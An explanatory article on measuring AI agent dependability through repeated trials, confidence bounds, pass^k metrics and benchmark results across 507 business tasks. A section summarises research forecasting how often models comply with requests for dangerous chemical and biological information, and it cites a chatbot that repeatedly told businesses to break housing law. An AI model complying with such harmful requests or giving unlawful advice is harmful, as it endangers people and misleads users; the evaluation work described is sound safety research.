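# Repeated trials and failure records as evidence that an AI system is dependable

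## What does it mean for an AI system to be dependable, and what does one success show?

Dependability is the degree to which users can justifiably rely on a system to do its job correctly in the conditions where they use it. The term comes from computer engineering and now also applies to AI systems built on large language models, which generate text piece by piece from probabilities learned in training. Such a system can complete a task correctly and fail at the same task an hour later, so one success is weak evidence that it is dependable. Better evidence comes from repeated trials, in which testers give the system the same task many times and count the successes, and from failure records, in which they describe what went wrong in enough detail to study it and test for it again.

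*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Dependability was originally defined as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", so the trust must rest on evidence. Under a second definition, which serves as a criterion, a dependable system avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, either because the system broke its specification or because the specification described the job badly.

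The criterion leaves room for judgement about what is acceptable. A failure rate of one in ten may be acceptable for a drafting tool but is not for a payment system. Reliability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "continuity of correct service", is one attribute of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

Engineers usually express reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why nobody can yet compute that probability properly for AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions through software tools. The calculation requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. But an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route,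 its users can ask for almost anything, and the data and software around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure what they can now and leave the formal guarantee for later. That seems the right order of work, but each measurement holds only for the tasks and conditions that the testers used, and applying it to real use takes a separate argument.

### Capability, reliability and consistency

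A system has the capability to do a task if it can do it at all. It is reliable at the task if it does it each time. It is consistent if it does the same thing each time, right or wrong. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, as a heading that also takes in robustness to changed conditions, well-judged confidence and limits on harm.)

Two agents can have the same accuracy score of 60% over repeated attempts at ten tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. Agent A completes the same six tasks on every attempt and always fails the other four. Agent B succeeds on six out of ten attempts at each task. A's owner can give the four tasks it fails to a person, but B's owner doesn't know which attempts to check.

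Rabanser and colleagues score this difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate on that task, and averaging the results across tasks. Agent A scores 1, because each of its rates is either 0 or 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that failed every attempt at every task would also score 1, so consistency alone is not a reason to choose an agent. The measured score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. For example, an agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0, but its measured score will average 0.2 with five runs per task.

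Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is automatically consistent, so a separate measure of consistency would be redundant if models improved that far. But they say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic work. Until models reach it, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests by chat. This example is adapted from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by the AI company Anthropic. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The tools let the agent verify a customer's identity, look up an order, read the refund policy, issue refunds of up to $100 and send a confirmation.

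A task is a fixed piece of work with a rule for judging the result. In this example, a customer asks, "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" The order cost $80 and arrived damaged, and the policy allows a refund. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up with one $80 refund to that customer and a closed ticket, and the log shows an identity check before the payment.

A trial is one attempt at the task, from a clean start (a new conversation, a reset database) to a judged result. A session is one continuous interaction, with its own context and any memory carried into it. A real customer may ask three other questions in a session before mentioning the refund. The grader, which judges the trial, can be a program that reads the database, another model that rates the tone of the messages, or a person.

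The result of a trial can depend on what the grader checks. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a trial, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. An agent may write that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. A trial also tests the model and the harness together, because the harness determines which tools the model gets and what text it sees. Replacing the harness therefore creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

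### Why the same request can end differently

Rabanser and colleagues imagine a refund agent that receives the same request five times under the same policy. It approves the request three times and refuses it twice. Several mechanisms can cause this inconsistency.

The most familiar source of variation between trials is sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 70% to a token that opens an approval and 30% to one that opens a refusal, about three trials in ten will begin with a refusal. Each new token depends on those before it, so the rest of the message and the agent's actions tend to follow from that opening. A refund also takes several steps. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each of six steps right, it will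 get all six right only about 74% of the time.

Testers can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Results can still differ because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. On ordinary hardware, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In a passage from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Horace He (2025) attributes the differences mainly to server load, rejecting a common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server groups requests from many users into batches, the batch size varies with traffic, and the order of the arithmetic for any one request can vary with the batch size. The last decimal places behind a refund decision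 can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

Morph, which sells deterministic code editing, lists 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs on its page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). A count of distinct texts doesn't show how many differed in substance. Rabanser and colleagues offer firmer evidence on outcomes. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, ran each task five times, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

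The agent's tools also add variation. The order database may time out in one trial and respond in the next, and a fragile agent may interpret the error as meaning the order doesn't exist. An update may also change the date format from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025, causing the agent to misjudge whether the refund window is still open.

The wording of a request also affects a model's reply. A shop assistant would treat "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" and "12345 came broken, I want my money back" as the same request, but they are different inputs to a model. Everything earlier in a conversation also feeds into the next reply. When Microsoft previewed its Bing chatbot in 2023, the chatbot's tone and claims drifted in long conversations, so Microsoft capped their length. A test that starts a new conversation for every request would miss that kind of failure.

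The grader can also vary. Anthropic lists non-determinism as a weakness of model-based graders, so such a grader may give different verdicts on the same performance.

### What one success is worth

Suppose an agent tries the refund task once and passes. Its true success rate, p, is the share of trials it would pass in the long run under the same conditions. The chance of passing a single trial is p, so an agent that succeeds half the time will produce this result half the time.

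The 95% lower confidence bound is the lowest success rate still compatible with the result at that level of confidence, meaning the lowest p that would give a result this good at least 5% of the time. With one pass in one trial that chance equals p, so the bound is 5%. Someone who has watched a single flawless refund can claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at least one time in twenty. (Longer runs of successes raise the bound, by an amount that depends on their number.)

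One pass favours an agent that succeeds 99% of the time over one that succeeds 50% of the time by 0.99 / 0.50, or about 2 to 1. A shop manager who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put about 66% on the better one. Suppose instead that she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one pass, the probability that the rate is below any value x is x². Her probability that the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time rises from 10% to 19%, and that it succeeds more than 99% of the time from 1% to about 2%.

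Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, their plain-language summary of the research, that an agent working on its own in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

A demonstration is even weaker evidence, because the presenter may have chosen the run. If a vendor tries the task five times and shows one success, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time will produce at least one about 97% of the time, and an agent that succeeds 99% of the time will almost always do so, so the demonstration barely helps distinguish them. If the grader judged it correctly, a success does establish that the agent is capable of the task under these conditions, at least sometimes.

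One failure refutes the claim that the agent never fails at the task, a claim that no number of successes could prove. But it barely narrows down the success rate, since by the same reasoning every rate up to 95% remains compatible with it. A failure is still much stronger evidence against a claim of very high reliability than a success is for it. An agent with a 50% success rate fails half the time and one with a 99% success rate fails once in a hundred, so a single failure favours the 50% rate by 50 to 1.

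A recorded failure is evidence against an agent only if the failure was real, so someone has to read the transcript before counting it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the grader marked it as a failure.

### The New York City chatbot

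In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that journalists asked it whether landlords must accept housing vouchers. One reporter got the correct answer, yes with rare exceptions. When ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten were told no.

A tester who had stopped at the one reporter's correct answer would have recorded a pass. The ten wrong answers agreed with one another, so their consistency would have reassured anyone who did not know the law. A bot that was right half the time would get all ten answers wrong in only about one of every thousand sets of ten. A low success rate would explain the pattern, and so would a change to the bot between the correct attempt and the others, which The Markup's count cannot rule out.

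Other attempts made it even harder to judge whether the bot was dependable. Quartz got a correct answer about tenants on rental assistance, but when it asked whether a boss may take a cut of workers' tips, it got much the same wrong answer as The Markup had. After the first article appeared, a tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and the bot answered no. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters describe putting his exact words to the bot twice and getting two answers drastically different from the one he got. One included a disclaimer they had never seen before, and they suspected that the city was altering the bot as they tested it.

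A city spokesperson told Quartz that the bot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". That may well have been true, but without the number of attempts, it fits a success rate of 30% as well as one of 99%. The city's small-business commissioner had set a much stricter standard at a panel that March, saying that government could not risk losing people's trust even once. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable", and according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by 4 February.

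## How many successful trials support a given claim?

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent 20 times on the same request and the agent succeeds every time. The agent may still have a failure rate of one in fifty, or even one in ten, and have passed all 20 trials by luck. The more trials the shop runs, the less likely such an agent is to pass them all, and a short calculation gives the probability.

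### Trials without a failure

Let f be the agent's true failure rate, and assume that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't make the next more or less likely. (Trials that share a cause of failure carry less information than their number suggests.) The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)^n. As with a single trial, setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% confidence bound:

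(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence that its agent fails on at most about one request in seven.

The 95% means that a tester who always sets upper bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rates are. Concluding that this particular agent has a 95% probability of failing less than 13.9% of the time requires a further assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test.

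For longer runs, n trials without a failure support a failure rate f of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, since the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f. By this rule, 300 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. For 20 trials the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

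A shop that knows what it wants to claim can run the calculation backwards:

| Claim: the agent fails at most | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Trials needed if one may fail (95%) | Clean trials needed (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials without a failure, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Rabanser and colleagues' range for unsupervised, high-stakes work goes up to 99.999% accuracy, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to support at 95% confidence.

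The column that allows one failure gives the n at which the chance of at most one failure, (1 − f)^n + nf(1 − f)^(n−1), drops to 5%. The extra trials make it less likely that a good agent will be rejected. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials is ten times better than a 1% claim requires, but it will still fail at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time. If the shop plans 473 trials and allows one failure, it will reject the same agent only about 8% of the time. The shop has to choose the plan before it starts. If it plans for 299 clean trials and one fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, which is too high to support the 1% claim.

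### Starting from a prior belief

The manager who treated every success rate as equally likely was using the Bayesian approach. This approach starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate, and updates it with the trial results to get a posterior. Unlike the confidence bound, the posterior gives the probability that this agent's failure rate is below a given value.

With her uniform prior, s successes in n trials give the posterior Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), a curve over the possible success rates p whose height is proportional to p^s (1 − p)^(n−s). Its mean, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is also the probability that the next trial will succeed. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula, the rule of succession, in the 18th century. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After 20 clean trials it gives 21/22, or 95.5%. The manager can also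 be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 13.3%, which is close to the 13.9% bound.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the same rule to software development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently dependable product on each of eight projects, someone who knows nothing else about the method should still assume a one in ten chance that the ninth product will fall short.

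When a test has produced no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior are both standard ways to express ignorance, but after 20 clean trials the first gives an expected failure rate of 4.5% and the second gives 2.4%. If the manager gives the vendor's figure of one failure in 1,000 as much weight as 1,000 trials of her own, her expected failure rate is 0.1% before the test and 0.098% after it, so nearly all of her confidence comes from the vendor.

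The estimate depends less on the prior when some trials fail. If the agent fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give failure rates of 2.1% and 2.0%, and the trusting manager has to raise her estimate tenfold, to about 1%. But highly dependable systems rarely fail during tests, so assessors usually have no failures to work with. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe the system is that dependable before she starts testing.

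According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses the difficulty of getting an assessor to state a prior that captures all of her beliefs and nothing more. The assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, and the calculation returns the most pessimistic result across all priors consistent with them.

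Suppose the manager will say only that she is 90% sure the agent fails at most once in 1,000 trials. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 1,000 and the other 10% on whichever higher rate makes the expected failure rate largest. Before any testing, that higher rate is 100%, so the expected failure rate could be as high as 10%. Twenty clean trials rule out an agent that always fails, and the worst higher rate is then about 5%. An agent that bad would probably have failed by now, so the expected failure rate is at most 0.29%. After 1,000 clean trials it is at most 0.104%. This upper bound never falls below 0.1%, however long the test, because the manager's statement allows a rate of exactly one in 1,000.

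Other versions use different beliefs or address different questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how Strigini and Povyakalo found the smallest probability that a system's next m runs will all succeed, given its past successes and earlier evidence that it is very reliable. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor include some confidence that the software has no faults, which trials without failures can strengthen. Such confidence seems hard to defend for an agent whose model picks its words at random. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives further worst-case probabilities of operation without failure.

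The method prevents the shape of the prior from adding hidden optimism, but it doesn't show whether the manager was justified in being 90% sure. In the example, that one belief reduces the expected failure rate after 20 trials from 4.5% to 0.29%, so it needs its own evidence.

### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer once in every 10,000 requests. A test of 1,000 trials will miss the fault about 90% of the time, since 0.9999^1,000 is 0.905. If the shop then handles 100,000 requests, it should expect about ten wrong payments. But 1,000 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, which would allow 300 wrong payments in 100,000. The shop needs 29,956 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

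Engineers of safety-critical systems faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil aircraft. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But if an assessor has no prior belief about a system and it has run for some period without failing, it has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again, so she would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

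In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

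Repairing faults as they are found does not make the required testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the failure rate needed for flight, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

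These durations depend on how often the system acts. Butler and Finelli's flight system handles ten inputs a second, so it needs a tiny failure rate per input to run for ten hours without failing. A system with the same overall reliability that handles one input a day, if tested at ten inputs a second, would be expected to reach its first failure in only 1.32 years. A refund agent is closer to the second system, because it handles separate requests and the shop can run many copies at once. If a trial lasts two minutes, 2,995 trials take about 100 hours on one copy or one hour on a hundred. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct. At five minutes per transcript, that would take one person 250 hours.

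Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles people drove in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to cover before its death rate could be compared with that one. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

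To show at 95% confidence that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years. This distance again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But cars that are roughly as safe as human drivers will have some fatal crashes. To estimate their fatality rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles, because the required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

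Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and the same fleet could drive that far in two months.

The record since then fits Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas, or about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about fifty. The comparison is feasible because Waymo's human benchmark for these crashes, 0.23 per million miles, is around twenty times the death rate that Kalra and Paddock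 used, and because the difference to be detected is far larger than 20%. For deaths alone, 220 million miles would still fall short of the 275 million needed, even if nobody had died.

These are the company's own figures, although it uses published methods and crash reports that it must file with the federal government. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post on such calculations, Koopman (2025) warns that the human baseline varies widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. He adds that every software update may invalidate the miles driven before it. A fleet that needs years to collect its evidence will have changed its software many times in that period.

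### Deciding when to stop

The bound for n clean trials assumes that n did not depend on the results. Suppose a tester keeps running the refund agent until it succeeds 20 times in a row and then reports only those 20 trials. An agent that fails 20% of the time will eventually do this, after about 430 trials on average. The tester would then claim a failure rate of at most 13.9%, which would always be false for this agent. If she reported all of the roughly 430 trials, readers would see about 86 failures.

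A more innocent version is to test until the results support the claim. A tester who wants to show a failure rate of at most 1% plans 299 trials, all of which must succeed, but one fails. She extends the test to 473 trials, which would be enough with one failure. After a second failure, she extends it to 628, which would be enough with two. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass any one of these tests at most 5% of the time, but with all three chances it would pass about 9.3% of the time. If she keeps extending the test this way indefinitely, it will eventually pass.

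Changing the agent between tests creates a similar problem. If a tester rewrites the agent's instructions after a failure, she has a new agent and must restart the count from zero. She should also report how many versions she tried, because if she tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, the probability that at least one completes 299 trials without a failure is about 64%.

The simplest remedy is to write down the stopping rule before the first trial and follow it. The rule can fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed, as in the table above, or it can end the test after a chosen number of failures, however long that takes. Butler and Finelli describe life tests of the second kind, with calculations designed for that rule.

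A sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester look at the results after every trial. Suppose the shop wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more and hopes the true rate is about 0.1%. The tester starts with a score of 1. After each success she multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, which is how much more likely a success is at the lower failure rate. After each failure she multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. She accepts the claim if the score reaches 20.

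If an agent fails at least 1% of the time, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the score is checked. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the expected score after each trial equals the score before it, as in a fair game. A player who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go below zero has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. At higher failure rates, the expected score falls with each trial, so the same limit holds. An agent with no failures reaches the threshold after 332 trials, so being able to check at any time requires 33 more trials than the fixed plan. A single failure along the way raises the total to 587.

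### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

All of these calculations treat a trial as a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test input by estimating how close it came to producing a failure. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models and wanted to predict whether a behaviour absent from a small test would appear when people sent the model many more queries.

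Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled in response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts on average, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a single trial would almost certainly record a pass. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how those highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

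The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to rarer queries. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches the shape of a Gumbel distribution, for which this plot is straight.

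For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in 10,000, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 1,000. The natural logarithm of this minimum probability goes from −9.2 to −6.9, so its size shrinks by a quarter. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

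Small risks can also add up across many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this combined risk and the risk from the worst single query.

The main experiments used generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. An underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

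The forecasts' average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A shop could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but should not quote it as a bound.

The forecasts also rest on assumptions that a test may not be able to check. The test queries must come from the same distribution as later queries, but attackers adapt their requests to the model and users find new purposes for it. The ten highest scores must lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and because the line is fitted to only ten points, it depends on which queries were in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. They expect the method to extend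 to billions of queries but did not test it at that scale.

For an agent, the elicitation probabilities may take many runs to measure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by choosing a specific output and reading its probability from the model. A wrong refund can follow from many different sequences of messages and tool calls, so the shop would have to run each request repeatedly. A hundred runs of each of 1,000 requests comes to 100,000 trials, more than three times the number needed to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 by direct testing. Even then, the runs may produce no failures to extrapolate from. When Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling, they took 100 outputs per query and raised this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour at all.

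## How often do current systems repeat a success?

Some researchers now run each task many times and publish the share of tasks that an AI agent completed on every attempt. Systems with similar average scores can differ widely on this measure. In one set of tests, two models each succeeded on a little under 60% of attempts, but one completed 231 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, while the other did so for only 68.

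### Three measures of success

Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A programmer who can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@10. A shop that uses the system to answer customers cares more about pass^10, because ten customers with the same problem all expect the right answer.

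The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite its result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. (They write the second figure as pass@8, but their explanation describes pass^8.)

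If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the model was dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

Suppose one refund agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. Both have a pass@1 of 80%. The first agent's pass^8, the chance that all eight trials of a task succeed, is 0.8⁸, or 17%, while the second's is 80%. The first agent scores higher on pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, with over 99.9% against 80%. Testers therefore have to calculate these measures for each task and then average them, because raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would give both agents 17%.

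Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the usual estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of all possible groups of k trials among the n recorded, the pass@k formula gives the share with at least one success, and the pass^k formula gives the share with no failures. A simpler alternative for pass^k, the plug-in formula, raises the observed success rate to the power k, giving (c/n)^k.

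The two formulas for pass^k can give very different results. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains all eight successes. The subset formula therefore gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in formula gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The plug-in figure is what pass^8 would be if the agent's true success rate were exactly 80%. The subset formula doesn't assume this, and its average over many tests equals the true value. For an agent whose true rate is 80%, the subset formula gives 100% after ten successes in ten trials, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. Over many tests, these results average 16.8%, the true value. The plug-in formula averages 28.7% over the same tests, because a lucky test raises its result more than an unlucky one lowers it. The subset formula varies too much to use on a single task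 but works well when averaged over hundreds of tasks.

### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, or 10,140 trials per model. The tasks come from five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A typical customer wants to change a booking or get a refund for part of an order.

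The test software, Thinkingbox, starts every trial with a fresh copy of the organisation's databases. Another model plays the customer or employee and reveals some details only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the databases with the expected result. The agent can reach that result in any way, but it fails if a record is wrong or missing, or if it made an extra change.

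| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 | 30.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 | 10.9% |

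Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, within the margin of error, but Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on nearly twice as many tasks. The contrast is even greater between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its result on any one attempt was much harder to predict than GPT-6 Astra's.

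The published pass^20 figures appear to mix two methods. Li and colleagues say they used the plug-in formula because the subset formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so can't separate models on hard tasks. Under the plug-in formula, a task passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, so most of the published figures are higher than the share of tasks passed every time.

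The figure for Opus 5, however, is exactly the share of tasks it passed every time (241 of 507). Its plug-in figure should be higher, since it averaged 12 successes on the 160 tasks where its results varied and probably came close to 20 on some of them. The paper's headline comparison of 47.5% for Opus 5 with 17.6% for Kimi-K3 therefore seems to compare a strict count with a more generous estimate. With the strict count for both, the gap is wider, at 47.5% to 13.4%.

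Even 20 successes in a row on a task show only that its failure rate is at most 13.9%, at 95% confidence. The 241 tasks that Opus 5 always passed are therefore good candidates for further testing, but the shop couldn't yet claim a failure rate of 1% or less on any one of them.

The simulated customer also affects the results. Its wording varies between trials, which is closer to real use than exact repetition. However, it is always cooperative and sometimes makes things up. Two models reviewed 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. An agent may have failed some trials because of errors in the customer's messages.

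On 477 of the tasks, the grader doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that issued the correct refund but described it wrongly would pass. Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks represent business work in general, and results varied by type of work. Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% of attempts at hotel bookings.

### Random and recurring failures

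An agent that fails a task at random may succeed on the next attempt, while a recurring failure happens on every attempt or nearly every one. Counts from Thinkingbox can be used to roughly separate the two. Tasks that a model never passed accounted for about 62% of failed trials for Opus 5 (106 tasks), 70% for GPT-6 Astra and 14% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's other failures were spread over 408 tasks that it sometimes completed.

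Most of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed were possible. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 116 of those 147.

Recurring failures are usually easier to manage than random ones, which can affect any request and take many trials to find. A single trial will normally expose a recurring failure, but one that nobody has found will affect every customer with the same problem, as when New York City's chatbot gave ten people the same wrong answer about housing vouchers.

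Different models can also share a recurring failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. Each task has several stages, and the result of one stage determines whether the next analysis would be valid, so the agent has to notice when it should stop or take another route.

Each model attempted every task three times. Depending on the model, it completed between 23% and 37% of tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times. It failed all three attempts on 63% to 77% of tasks. How the attempts failed is more informative than the count, because three failures are not enough to show that a failure recurs. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time.

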